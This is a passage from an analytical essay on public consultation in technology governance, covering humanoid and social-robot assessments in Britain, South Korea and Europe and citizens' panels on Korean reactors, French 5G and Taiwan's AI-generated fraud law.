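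The office thanked many contributors and reviewers, mostly academics but also robot firms such as Shadow Robot and public bodies such as the National Health Service. They included no trade unions or citizens' panels. Readers could email their views. The office also helped turn its analysis into a poster for primary schools, according to the Government Office for Science's *Children embrace the future with humanoid school project*. Teachers could use the poster to start a discussion, but its aim was to get children excited about science, not to seek their advice.

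The authors considered it highly uncertain how and how soon humanoids would improve, whether they would be worth their cost, and whether the public would accept them. They called safety and standards key to preventing harm in public and private settings, and left open how to avoid greater inequality and threats to privacy.

On 18 November 2025 a member of parliament cited the assessment by name in a written question asking whether the technology department planned a regulatory framework, or minimum safety and cybersecurity standards, for humanoid robots sold to consumers. The assessment thus had a modest but easily traced effect. It gave a legislator a reason, or at least an occasion, to put the question to a minister.

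The junior minister announced no new rules in his reply of 26 November, *Robots* (Narayan, 2025). He pointed to voluntary codes of practice and to an existing law that sets minimum security requirements for internet-connected consumer products. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre was assessing "what if any guidance for robotics manufacturers would be valuable".

All of this concerns hacking, but the member had also asked about safety, and a humanoid that is secure against hackers can still fall on a toddler. General product-safety law covers some of that risk, but Narayan did not mention that law or say whether it was adequate for a heavy machine that walks around a home.

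A member of the House of Lords asked more broadly in March 2026 how the government had assessed the use of artificial intelligence in robots and machinery, and whether it planned to regulate it. Lloyd of Effra (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government on 19 March that it was accelerating adoption through £52 million for Robotics Adoption Hubs, which give businesses the expertise to use these systems. She said the government would legislate where needed, based on evidence of "any serious gaps".

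The policy was therefore to speed up deployment, as in the Netherlands, and to wait for evidence before adding conditions. Waiting faces Collingridge's dilemma, because the best evidence of a gap in the rules for household humanoids would be a series of injuries in homes. A government could get some evidence earlier by requiring trials before sale or reports of near misses, but neither minister proposed this.

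Although the question was what assessment the government had made, Lloyd of Effra did not mention the humanoid assessment or a companion assessment of robotics that the same office had published the same day.

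## Citizens consulted about robots in South Korea and Europe

South Korea's government has a legal duty to consult the public when it assesses a new technology, unlike the bodies behind the Dutch, Finnish and British reports. In April 2020 it published an assessment of social robots, which recognise people and interact with them. In late 2021 an EU-funded project asked 742 people, most of them European, what they thought of robots and what rules they wanted. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Brussels later held smaller local events about robots.

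### The Korean duty to assess new technologies

The Framework Act on Science and Technology, in force since 17 July 2001, requires the South Korean government to assess in advance how new technologies will affect the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment. The government must then reflect the results in policy. On paper, this gives the assessments more influence than the Danish panels had, because the Danish parliament did not even have to reply to them. However, the duty falls on the science ministry, which also promotes new technology. The ministry delegates the work to KISTEP, a public institute that plans and evaluates research programmes.

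Only experts took part in the 2003 pilot assessment, which covered combinations of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. Civic groups and the left-wing Democratic Labor Party complained that the ministry could not be impartial, that citizens had no way to take part and that the purpose was unclear. 오, who worked at KISTEP, defended the ministry in *“한국형” 기술영향평가의 모색*. 오 called it unusual and progressive for a government to open such a debate itself, but agreed that citizens needed a larger role.

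Under the plan that 오 described in 2005, a committee of about ten people agrees on the conclusions. The minister appoints six of its members. The others are the chairs of two expert subcommittees, a secretary and one representative of a citizens' forum. The forum has about ten lay members, who discuss the subcommittees' findings and send their views to the committee. The results then go to the ministry, which reports them to the National Science and Technology Council. The Korean forum mainly responds to what experts have already found, whereas a Danish panel wrote its own questions and report.

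### Who joined the citizens' forums

KISTEP has changed the format several times. It first tried a forum in 2006, on computing built into everyday surroundings. In 2008 a civic group ran a citizens' jury for KISTEP, choosing jurors by lot and balancing them by sex, age and region. Since 2011 the government has carried out an assessment each year, usually with a forum of about 15 volunteers. It began taking comments online in 2012.

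The most detailed evidence on the forums comes from 김, 정 and 배's evaluation of the system from the standpoint of public participation, *시민참여 관점에서의 기술영향평가제도 개선방안 연구*. They analysed a survey of 79 of the 80 participants in five forums between 2011 and 2014. Forty-three per cent, the largest group, had heard about the forum from somebody they knew. About half the members of a typical forum were university students in their twenties, and most came from Seoul or surrounding Gyeonggi province. KISTEP struggled to fill even 15 places.

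The lack of older members matters a good deal in a consultation about robots. A widow of 80 who lives alone with a companion robot could say from experience whether people become too attached to one, which a student of 22 can only imagine.

Most participants thought the process was fair. 김 and colleagues were more critical, pointing out that the organisers tended to choose technologies over which interests did not clash sharply, and that the scientists who explained a technology usually stood to gain from its development. Participants may therefore have thought the process was fair without hearing from a well-informed opponent.

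The forum's opinions were also only advisory. The legal duty to reflect results in policy covers the assessment as a whole, so citizens influence policy only as far as the committee adopts their views. In 2017, South Korea's government promised more influence to a citizens' panel on two nuclear reactors. Hwangbo and Park (2023), in *A Study on Technology Assessment Factors and Direction of Progress*, write that technology assessment still has no central role in Korean science policy, although the studies they cite for this are from 2011 to 2014.

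### The social-robot assessment

The ministry published its findings on social robots as a booklet on 7 April 2020. Hwang writes in *The Future of Humans Seen Through the Future of Social Robots* that a committee of experts on technology, the humanities and society contributed to it, along with a citizens' forum and members of the public who commented online. The concerns included excessive dependence on robots, leaks of personal information and legal responsibility for accidents. The ministry announced these as a joint result, so it is hard to tell what the citizens contributed.

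The ministry probably recruited the forum much as it did for its next assessment, on medical treatment tailored to a patient's genes and habits. According to Hwang's *'Precision Medicine' Technology Impact Assessment... Discussion on the Era of Customized Healthcare*, citizens had two weeks to apply for that later forum through the websites of the ministry and KISTEP, and it then met four times over two months. The meetings gave members time to learn the subject, but an open call again favours people who already follow science policy or know someone who does.

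The booklet included policy recommendations, and the ministry distributed it to other ministries and public institutions. Lee Seok-rae, the director responsible, hoped it would lead to a broad discussion, including about what is unique to humans. This was a modest aim, because the law requires the government to reflect the results of the exercise in policy.

Other parts of the government were already working to increase the use of robots. In August 2019 the state robot agency, KIRIA, announced a survey of potential users in its *2020 Market Creation Robot Demonstration Project Demand Survey* (2019). The project aimed to test finished robots with real customers, stimulate demand and enlarge the domestic market. *반려로봇 파이보와 살아가는 세상*, a set of slides by 박 and 기 from the robot maker Circulus, dates both a state programme that supplied robots to vulnerable people and the start of the social-robot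 assessment to 2019. The slides mention care for older people and for children. If the dates are right, the government was giving robots to the people most likely to become dependent on them while its own assessors were still considering dependence.

It is hard to connect any later decision to the booklet. Since November 2023 a revised robot law has allowed certified outdoor robots to use pavements, and operators must insure them. Insurance helps with one problem in the booklet by paying for accidents. But lawmakers would have had to decide who pays when a delivery robot hits a pedestrian even without an assessment of social robots. Delivery robots also differ from social robots in that few people grow attached to them.

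### The humanoid strategy of 2025

In May 2025 the science ministry presented a draft strategy for humanoids to officials and to experts from industry, universities and research institutes. Its targets are robots that can do simple tasks by 2030, communicate without words by 2035 and work as personal assistants by 2040, according to Financial News' *Humanoid Robot, Reads Human Expressions and Replaces Parts by Itself* (2025). One of the draft's nine technical tasks is to develop robots that read people's expressions, gaze and gestures and offer help before anyone asks. AI Matters' *과기정통부, AI 휴머노이드 핵심기술 개발에 5년간 216억원 투입한다* (2025) reported that in July the ministry committed 21.6 billion won over five years to core technology for humanoids.

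A personal assistant that watches its owner's face all day would make dependence and data leaks worse problems than they were in 2020. Although the ministry had published the booklet itself, it did not present the strategy as a response to these problems.

The 2001 law would allow the ministry to assess humanoids too. 오 thought a suitable subject should be new but not remote, of interest to several ministries, clearly defined and not too broad. Humanoid robots meet these criteria fairly well. The time would also be right in Collingridge's terms, because the ministry could still redirect much of the research at little cost.

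### Robotics4EU and its 742 participants

The European project, Robotics4EU, ran from January 2021 to December 2023 with about €3 million from the European Commission. It covered robots in health care, food and farming, infrastructure inspection and flexible manufacturing. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Robotics4EU*, the board, by then a foundation, developed the methods for consulting citizens and organised the consultation.

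In October and November 2021, the 742 participants met in 141 workshops in about 12 countries, mainly in the EU but also in the United States and South Korea. In *Paranoid about androids*, Smith describes self-organised groups of four to nine people who watched videos, looked at pictures of robots, talked and answered questions. This took each participant far less time than the eight days of a Danish consensus conference. But participants cannot get answers to follow-up questions from a video, and people who organise or join such a group are probably more interested in robots than other people are.

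The discussion reduced the share of participants who felt positive about robots from 75 to 63 per cent, according to preliminary figures. An ordinary opinion poll would have recorded only the higher figure. Mette Vinggaard Hellerung of the Danish Board of Technology was not surprised by the fall, because the organisers had asked people to think about possible harms. The workshops therefore cannot show whether people would have changed their minds without those questions. They do suggest that much of the initial support was not very firm, since about one person in eight withdrew it after a single meeting.

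The project also collected 1,232 survey responses in 15 countries. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, they came from policy makers, the robotics community and the general population, so they are weak evidence of what citizens in particular think. Respondents named unemployment, safety, surveillance, inconsistent regulation and lack of education as the main obstacles to wider use of robots.

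### Karlsruhe and Brussels

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) took humanoid robots to places such as nurseries, schools and museums, where people could meet them. The project was one of KIT's "real-world labs", which do research in everyday settings, and the state of Baden-Württemberg gave KIT €800,000 for it. KIT's *RealWorldLab robotics AI* lists engineers, economists and the institute's technology assessors among the partners.

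KIT's *Karlsruhe* (2023) advertised two citizens' evenings in November 2023, each three and a half hours long. One was about how people wanted to live with robots in Karlsruhe, and the other was about the question "My robot – my carer?" In *Robotics/AI in society*, Maia, Nierling and colleagues (2022) had planned such events to find out citizens' wishes and needs.

At a day-long dialogue on artificial intelligence in October 2021, Karlsruhe residents had already told the institute that they wanted a more transparent weighing of opportunities and risks, more information about research at KIT, and chances to experience the systems in use. The robot visits matched the last of these wishes, which was probably the easiest for a robotics laboratory to grant.

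In October 2024 the Robots and the City project held three workshops in Brussels, the first titled "Citizen Needs in the Smart City". *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the 40 participants were civil servants, 35 per cent came from industry and 15 per cent were academics. The participants started with the city's problems, then moved on to ideas for robots and finally to prototypes.

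The participants were people who might buy, build or study a city's robots. They lived in or near Brussels and could speak from experience, but a street cleaner or a blind pedestrian would have had different worries about robots on the pavement. The results are therefore best read as the opinions of well-informed stakeholders. These opinions are still useful because a civil servant who distrusts a robot may be able to stop a town hall from using it.

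### Tasks, limits and conditions

Most Robotics4EU participants expected robots to be good for society and jobs. One from Malta hoped robots would reduce dangerous and repetitive work, and one from Portugal thought they would be indispensable to an ageing society. The Brussels group also discussed robots for dangerous or unpopular work, and imagined robots at municipal service desks translating and helping people fill in forms.

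Robotics4EU participants found it more acceptable for robots to look after older people and patients with dementia than to look after children. Yet CORDIS lists health care among the three largest worries, along with military robots and robots with advanced artificial intelligence. These results are compatible, since someone may prefer robots caring for older people to robots caring for children without wanting either.

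The preference is still awkward, because a patient with dementia would find it hard to object. Van der Schoor and colleagues warn that care robots can patronise older people, reduce their human contact and make them emotionally dependent. If a hospital took the survey as permission to start with its dementia ward, it would be relying on the consent of people who do not live there.

Robotics4EU participants were clearest about limiting military robots, which more than 90 per cent wanted regulation to restrict. Forty-six per cent strongly disagreed with giving robots rights similar to those of humans, and 40 per cent with rights similar to those of animals. The European Parliament had rejected legal personality for artificial intelligence a year earlier, although nothing links that decision to the participants' views.

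Several of their conditions concerned the companies. More than 75 per cent thought engineers and designers should be accountable for what they create. A Slovak participant distrusted the corporations more than the robots, and others worried about hacking and stolen data. Sixty per cent expected inequality to increase if robots became able to do many human jobs, and some wanted guaranteed social security for people who lost their jobs.

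The Brussels group had more to say about design. When the researchers demonstrated prototypes, participants found quick movements unpredictable and trusted the machines less. They also questioned why a robot should imitate a human or an animal if this did not make it more useful, citing two-legged logistics robots. Legs help a robot on stairs but not on the flat floor of a warehouse. Participants did admit that a human-like appearance could make a robot easier to relate to.

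Responsibility for accidents and control of data came up in Korea, in Robotics4EU and in Brussels. The STOA study for the European Parliament, written by experts without a citizens' panel, had already identified both in 2016. The citizens in Robotics4EU mainly added a judgement about where robots belong. Engineers cannot learn from a safety test that people would more readily accept a robot in a nursing home than in a nursery.

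### What Robotics4EU did with the answers

Robohub's *Have a say on these robotics solutions before they enter the market!* (2022) invited readers to comment for the project on robots that were in development or had just gone on sale, including one that takes throat swabs and a humanoid that assists medical staff. The project promised to pass the answers directly to the makers for use in further development. It collected comments from 1,045 people on 11 robots, according to Robotics4EU's *Charting the Course*.

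This was the most direct way for citizens to influence robots in any of these projects. A maker who learned that patients disliked seeing a swab arm come towards them could change the arm's path before the next version. But the makers could also ignore the comments, and a company that has almost finished a product is unlikely to cancel it because of a survey.

The project also produced the Responsible Robotics Compass, a voluntary online checklist that helps developers find legal and social risks and record what they have done about them. According to CORDIS, users added four new recommendations within a week of the European Robotics Forum, a trade and research meeting, so developers can evidently keep the checklist current.

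The project addressed its policy proposals to the EU and national governments. In Robotics4EU's *Responsible Robotics Advocacy Report* (2024), it called for:

- an EU expert group to make the rules for robots more consistent, with ethics and safety guidelines to complement the laws on machinery and artificial intelligence;
- better methods of testing, and safety standards that also take account of efficiency and ease of use;
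- help for small companies in meeting ethical and legal requirements;
- talks between industry, policy makers and workers' representatives about changes to jobs;
- compulsory ethics courses for students of engineering and computer science;
- publicity campaigns and a place for citizens in EU discussions.

Several of these proposals respond to participants' comments on safety, regulation and jobs. The strongest demand in the workshops, for limits on military robots, is not among the main recommendations, perhaps because defence was outside the project's four areas. There is also no proposal to keep robots out of child care. The project's advice to governments left out most of the limits that citizens set on where robots should work, but kept the conditions that would help makers sell robots with fewer objections.

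### Did the organisers only want acceptance?

Critics object that such projects seek the public's acceptance of robots that governments and companies have already decided to introduce. The organisers' own words support this. EPTA's *Robotics4EU* gives the project's purpose as "a more widespread adoption" of robots, and CORDIS's *AI robots in our lives* says that the project encouraged debate to promote social acceptance. Slides by Gitsoudis (2022) list greater awareness of robots' positive impact among the project's conclusions, alongside solving safety and privacy problems. A Danish participant in the workshops made a similar criticism, saying that "the EU would like to manipulate us into liking them".

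The Karlsruhe researchers also named "sharing life with robots" as a goal of their lab. In Korea, 오 listed both social acceptance and holding science to account among the purposes of technology assessment. 김 and colleagues cite a warning by the Korean scholar Park Hee-je that governments could misuse assessment to weaken resistance to new technology.

The organisers argue that people will accept robots only if makers deal with their concerns, so someone has to find out what those concerns are. In CORDIS's *Ethical innovation could turn scepticism into acceptance in robotics*, Lucas de Bont, who coordinated Robotics4EU, said the project studied citizens to try to give their concerns priority in development. The Danish Board of Technology went further and wanted companies to learn "how and to what extent" citizens would like robots to shape society. Agnes Delaborde, who worked on the project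 at the French national testing laboratory, thought the public should discuss realistic uses before it was too late to have a say.

The fall from 75 to 63 per cent is good evidence against the charge of manipulation. Organisers who only wanted to make people like robots probably would not have asked them to dwell on possible harms or told a magazine about the result.

But an honest consultation can still leave out the most important question. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe this problem in a citizens' jury they helped to run, in which about 20 Brussels residents considered an imaginary artificial intelligence system that would ration electricity during a shortage. The jury gave people without expertise a chance to contribute what they knew, but its format narrowed the problem they could discuss, and the results risked confirming the technology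 under study. The researchers' criticism is more credible because they had reason to present their own jury as a success.

Robotics4EU had the same weakness. Participants who wanted better data protection could hope to reach a maker or an official who would act on it, but those who wanted fewer robots had no comparable route. The project sent its comments on products to the people selling them and wrote its policy advice to increase the use of robots. Consultation could therefore improve the conditions on which robots come into use, as the organisers held, but it had little chance of slowing their adoption, as their critics said.

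The wording of the questions contributes to this. The topic of the Karlsruhe evening, how people wanted to live with robots, presupposed that they would, much as the 2003 Danish briefing presupposed environmental economics. Organisers could easily ask first whether a particular nursery or care home should have a robot at all, but they have less reason to do so when their grant is for wider adoption.

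## Citizens' panels on reactors, 5G and online fraud

Robotics4EU could only advise, but panels in South Korea, France and Taiwan dealt with governments that could slow a technology or set conditions on it. In 2017 the South Korean government suspended work on two nuclear reactors while citizens considered whether the country should finish them. In 2020 a French citizens' assembly asked for a halt to 5G mobile networks. Taiwan's digital ministry consulted citizens about deceptive AI-generated content in March 2024, and in July parliament passed a law covering fraudulent advertisements.

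### South Korea's unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors on the south-eastern coast. Construction was already 28.8 per cent complete, according to *Approaches to Address Increasing Complexity of Sustainability Challenges in East Asia* (2018), a report from the Japanese research institute IDE-JETRO. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives 29.5 per cent and says the project had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Keeping his promise would mean writing off that money and damaging the local economy. Moon set up a committee to put the question to the public and, as Aju Business Daily reported, promised to respect its recommendation.

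The committee ran a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Each participant fills in a questionnaire and the organisers count the answers, whereas the members of a Danish panel write a joint text.

The process lasted from 24 July to 20 October 2017. The committee interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. It then invited 500 of those willing to take part, chosen to match the country in sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Participedia records that 478 of them came to an orientation on 16 September. Twelve days later the committee mailed them a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power, and the main organisations on each side wrote the chapters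 for and against the reactors. After a final session from 13 to 15 October, 471 people voted.

This design avoided two faults of the consultations on robots by letting opponents of the reactors present their case in their own words and allowing the panel to stop the project.

In the telephone survey, 36.6 per cent wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6 per cent wanted to stop, and 35.8 per cent were undecided. By the start of the panel's final session, support for finishing had risen to 44.7 per cent and support for stopping to 30.7 per cent. In the final vote, when participants had to choose one or the other, 59.5 per cent voted to resume construction and 40.5 per cent to stop (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). The 19-point gap was well outside the survey's 3.6-point margin of error. Both sides gained support, but on balance the undecided favoured finishing by nearly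 two to one. Participants gave a stable supply of electricity as a main reason.

When asked about energy policy in general, 53.2 per cent of the panel wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power and only 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. Many people evidently thought that the country should build fewer reactors in future but finish the ones it had started.

Moon accepted the result within days. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he promised to "quickly resume" construction and asked people who had supported his election pledge to accept the outcome too. He kept his longer-term plan to phase out nuclear power, which the next president abandoned in 2022. The panel's decision on the two reactors took effect at once and was hard to undo, but its general preference for less nuclear power remained policy only until the government changed.

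### The cost of a three-month pause

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-controlled company building the reactors, expected to spend about 100 billion won ($88 million) looking after the equipment and the site during the pause, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. That is about 6 per cent of what the project had already cost. It is a large sum for a consultation, but the builders of a project this size could absorb it, and the loss would have been much greater if the panel had voted to stop.

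The government and the company, not the panel, arranged the pause before anyone had chosen the participants, and the panel's vote ended it. Nearly a third of the work was already done, but the pause at least kept Collingridge's dilemma from getting worse while the panel deliberated.

As a follow-up to the deliberation, a group of ordinary citizens has observed the construction and testing of the reactors since 2018 and made suggestions, according to Kim, a reporter for the newspaper Asia Economy. Nothing suggests that the group can stop the work.

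The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the poll for allowing too little time and for paying too little attention to people who lived near the plant. The second criticism is more serious, because a random sample represents groups in proportion to their size, regardless of how much they stand to lose. Ulsan, where the plant is, has just over one million of South Korea's roughly 51 million people, so a proportional sample of 471 would include about 11 of them. A national panel of 150 on hospital robots would have the same problem, since it might include only one or two nurses.

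### France's climate convention and 5G

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for the Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. According to CESE (2020), the advisory council that organised it, the convention brought together 150 people chosen by lot to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They worked for more than eight months and delivered 149 proposals on 21 June 2020.

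Macron had promised to send the climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. He had apparently ruled out selecting among them first, though parliament or the voters could still reject them. Attac France, a campaign group that admired the convention, complained in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) that the government had stayed vague throughout about how it would treat the proposals and that Macron wanted to act as the final filter after all.

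One of the convention's proposals was to suspend the introduction of 5G until studies had assessed its effects on health and the climate. The text appears in an amendment that deputies later tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. François Ruffin, a left-wing deputy, told the house that 98 per cent of the convention had voted for the moratorium and that members saw no real use for 5G. The convention voted on groups of proposals, so the 98 per cent probably refers to a set of digital measures and not to the moratorium alone.

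On 29 June Macron received the members and explicitly rejected three proposals: a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He accepted the other 146, and so formally accepted the 5G moratorium. A document from the Collectivité de Corse, Corsica's regional authority, describes him as having approved it. But he had not mentioned 5G, as Ruffin pointed out the next day in the Assemblée nationale's *Moratoire sur la 5G*. The same day, the junior minister for industry confirmed that the state would auction the first 5G frequencies in September, according to a later written question, the Assemblée nationale's *Pour un moratoire sur le déploiement de la 5G*.

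Macron made his refusal clear on 14 September, when he told an audience of technology entrepreneurs that he did not believe in an "Amish model" for solving environmental problems. Clémentine Autain, another left-wing deputy, complained in the Assemblée nationale that he had arrogantly closed the debate, as if the convention's opinion did not matter.

### An auction that had already slipped by five months

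The main auction began on 29 September 2020, as Arcep (2020), the French telecoms regulator, had announced. In return for commitments on coverage and service, Orange, SFR, Bouygues Telecom and Free Mobile had each already obtained 50 of the 310 megahertz of spectrum, which left 110 to auction. Together the four operators paid about €2.8 billion.

Arcep had already postponed the 5G auction once during the pandemic, from April to late September. It had also dropped a requirement that each operator launch 5G in at least two cities before the end of 2020. Hardly anyone objected to these administrative changes, so a further delay was clearly possible.

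Martin Bouygues, whose group owns Bouygues Telecom, thought 5G was far from mature and asked the French government to postpone the spectrum auction by a few more months, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale. He may have had commercial reasons, since a weaker bidder gains from extra time, but his request makes it hard to argue that a short moratorium would have ruined the industry.

A moratorium of about seven months would have let the government wait for two studies of 5G. In December 2020, an expert council on climate policy reported that 5G could add several million tonnes a year to France's carbon footprint by 2030. The national health agency published its study in April 2021 and thought it unlikely that 5G in these frequencies posed a new health risk. The health findings would probably have changed nothing, but the climate findings could have supported conditions in the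 licences, such as limits on energy use, before the operators paid for them.

### What became of the other proposals

Macron's figure of 146 accepted proposals is a poor guide to what happened, since it includes the 5G moratorium. Reporterre, an environmental news site sympathetic to the convention, calculated in March 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent of the proposals unchanged. A month earlier, at their last meeting, the convention's members had rated the government's treatment of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10. Neither judgement is neutral. Counting weakened versions as successes would give a much higher figure than Reporterre's, and the proposals also differ greatly in importance.

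The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. In June 2020 Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental groups, reviewed Macron's replies and noted that he would go no further than two and a half hours, a limit he had announced before the convention finished its work. France's climate law of August 2021 used that limit. The government would probably have done much the same without the convention, so listing this as a proposal that parliament adopted in a weaker form could overstate the convention's influence.

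Macron postponed decisions on other proposals. He wanted ministers to discuss a ban on polluting vehicles in city centres with associations of local politicians, and according to Réseau Action Climat he did not indicate what he would do about airport extensions. The convention had no effect on the proposal that would have slowed a technology most directly, though it may have had more effect on measures that are less visible than flights or 5G.

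### Taiwan's online assembly of March 2024

Fraudsters in Taiwan were running advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments, often with AI-generated faces or voices. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, wanted citizens to say what the government and large platforms should do about such deceptive content.

*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the official report from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes how the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and chose participants from the 1,760 valid replies to match the population in sex, age and region. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met on a video platform that Stanford University had developed. The platform divided them into 44 groups, gave them turns to speak and encouraged quiet members to contribute. Twelve groups consisted of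 people who worked in digital industries. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts, and participants filled in a questionnaire before and after the assembly. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, confirms the date, the attendance and the assembly's four topics.

A panel held online in one afternoon takes little time, so busy people can join. But fewer than 1 per cent of people who got a text message replied, and about 88 per cent of participants had a college or university education. Few participants were older people with little schooling, who may be easier targets for online fraud.

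After the discussion, 85.3 per cent agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for reliable information, and 86.2 per cent agreed that the government should. Many people must have agreed with both, so the survey shows that they wanted somebody to act but not who they thought should. Support for most of the stricter measures was very high before the discussion and fell slightly afterwards. The share who wanted substantial fines for platforms that misused artificial intelligence fell by 4.4 points to 85.5 per cent.

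The discussion changed opinion substantially on one point. The share of participants who wanted platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from about 83 per cent to 55.6 per cent. The report does not explain the fall, but participants may have learned that fraudsters would also read the disclosures.

On 17 April Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang asked them to label AI-generated content and name its sources, suspend users who persistently deceived others, and build signatures or watermarks into the tools that generate content. The ministry had become the regulator of large advertising platforms that same week. Because Tang would soon supervise Meta and Google, they had more reason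 to listen than a survey alone would have given them.

### How much of the anti-fraud law came from the assembly?

Less than seven weeks after the assembly, on 9 May 2024, the cabinet approved a draft of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Parliament passed the act on 12 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor* (2024), and it took effect on 31 July. It also increases prison sentences for large frauds.

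Tang later wrote on a personal website that the assembly produced three measures: platforms should label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, pay for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and face slower connections if they did not comply. By this account, 85 per cent of participants agreed, the law passed with support from several parties, and advertisements that impersonated people had fallen by 94 per cent by 2025. Tang added in a speech that all three ideas survived the final vote and that the remaining 15 per cent could live with them.

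The official report lists no vote on any of these three measures, and its figures of about 85 per cent are for broader statements, such as the one on fines. The groups may well have proposed the measures, since Tang has attributed each one to a particular discussion room and the report says that participants leaned towards giving every user an anonymous digital identity.

Much of the law was also under way before the assembly met. Days earlier, Tang told visitors from two American institutes that Taiwan would extend identity checks from political advertisements to all advertisements that year, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*. Tang added that a platform that knowingly ran a fraudulent investment advertisement was already liable for the victim's loss. Police rules from autumn 2023 gave platforms 24 hours to remove such advertisements,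 with a fine of NT$120,000 for each breach and NT$600,000 after the fifth, according to Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*.

The table compares the main provisions. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, sets them out article by article.

| Provision of the 2024 law | Closest result in the citizens' survey | What came before the assembly |
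|---|---|---|
| Platforms verify who places and who pays for an advertisement | No question listed | Tang had announced it |
| Advertisements disclose AI-generated likenesses of people | 89.7% wanted users to label AI-generated content | YouTube had introduced its own labels that month |
| Platforms remove suspected fraud within 24 hours of learning of it | No question listed | A similar rule for investment advertisements |
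| Platforms suspend the accounts of suspected fraudsters | 86.9% wanted to suspend serious offenders temporarily | Unclear |
| Platforms that fail to act share liability for victims' losses | No question listed | A similar rule for investment advertisements |
| Fines of up to NT$10 million (about $345,000) | 85.5% wanted substantial fines for misuse of artificial intelligence | Smaller fines for investment advertisements |
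| Slower or blocked connections for serious breaches | 83.5% wanted to suspend AI systems that broke the standards | Unclear |

The duty to disclose AI-generated likenesses is the provision the citizens are most likely to have influenced, and the official report describes it as meeting public expectations. But four days after the assembly, Tang was already describing how the draft defined an advertising platform, in *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Officials had evidently written at least part of the draft before they could have studied the results.

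The assembly probably helped more with the politics. Two earlier attempts to regulate digital services, in 2018 and 2022, never reached debate in parliament, according to *Taiwan Counters FIMI* by IORG, a Taiwanese group that studies information manipulation. After the January 2024 elections, no party had a majority. Tang said the plan was to show legislators what people of all parties already wanted and ask them to pass it as soon as possible. Evidence of such support gives a minister an answer to the charge of censorship, which is a serious worry in Taiwan. But parliament might have acted without the assembly, because fraud losses were already an urgent problem and the government had been running an anti-fraud programme since July 2022, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice.

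The identity checks became compulsory on 1 January 2025. In May the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $34,000) over two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had placed and paid for them. If the 94 per cent fall is accurate, the law worked very well against this kind of advertisement, though some fraudsters may have moved to private messages. The figure measures the law's success, so the assembly deserves credit for it only to the extent that it influenced the law.

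### Promises, speed and money

Moon made the clearest promise and kept it. He had given the panel one question with two possible answers, so everyone could see whether he followed its answer. Macron's promise was nearly as bold but covered 149 proposals of very different kinds, and he could accept almost all of them in a speech while his ministers carried on as before. Tang promised only to pass the results on. The government could easily keep that promise, partly because the citizens wanted what it was already planning.

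The French convention was also the slowest. Its members began meeting in October 2019, and a law followed almost two years later. The Korean panel took three months, and the Taiwanese assembly met for an afternoon. Speed depended less on the citizens than on whether officials had a decision ready to make. Korean ministers only had to tell a company to start building again, and Taiwanese ministers were already preparing a bill.

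The cost of a pause fits Collingridge's argument that changing course becomes more expensive as a technology is deployed. In South Korea the builders already had workers and machines on site, and a three-month pause cost $88 million. In France the operators had not yet paid for their frequencies, so waiting would mainly have postponed their sales and the state's income. Moon nevertheless arranged the more expensive pause himself, because he needed a way out of an election promise that had become expensive, and the panel gave him one. Macron refused the cheaper pause because he wanted 5G and had no use for a delay.

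General-purpose robots are closer to the French case. If a city suspended new permits for delivery humanoids for six months while a panel met, the robots' makers would lose some sales, but few of these companies have built anything in the city that would stand idle.

### Who gave the panel the right to decide?

Critics object that a panel chosen by lot has no authority to decide such matters, because voters cannot remove its members for a bad decision as they can a president or a deputy. The objection is especially hard to answer in the Korean case, where the electorate had just chosen a president who promised to cancel the reactors, and an unelected panel of 471 people then overturned his promise.

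Defenders can reply that an election is an imprecise way to decide about two reactors, because people voted for Moon for many reasons. Only 27.6 per cent of those surveyed that summer wanted to stop construction. Moon argued that democracy becomes perfect "when people have the right to discuss" and accept the outcome. He kept the legal power to decide, and voters could punish him if they disliked how he used it. In France and Taiwan, elected parliaments passed the laws.

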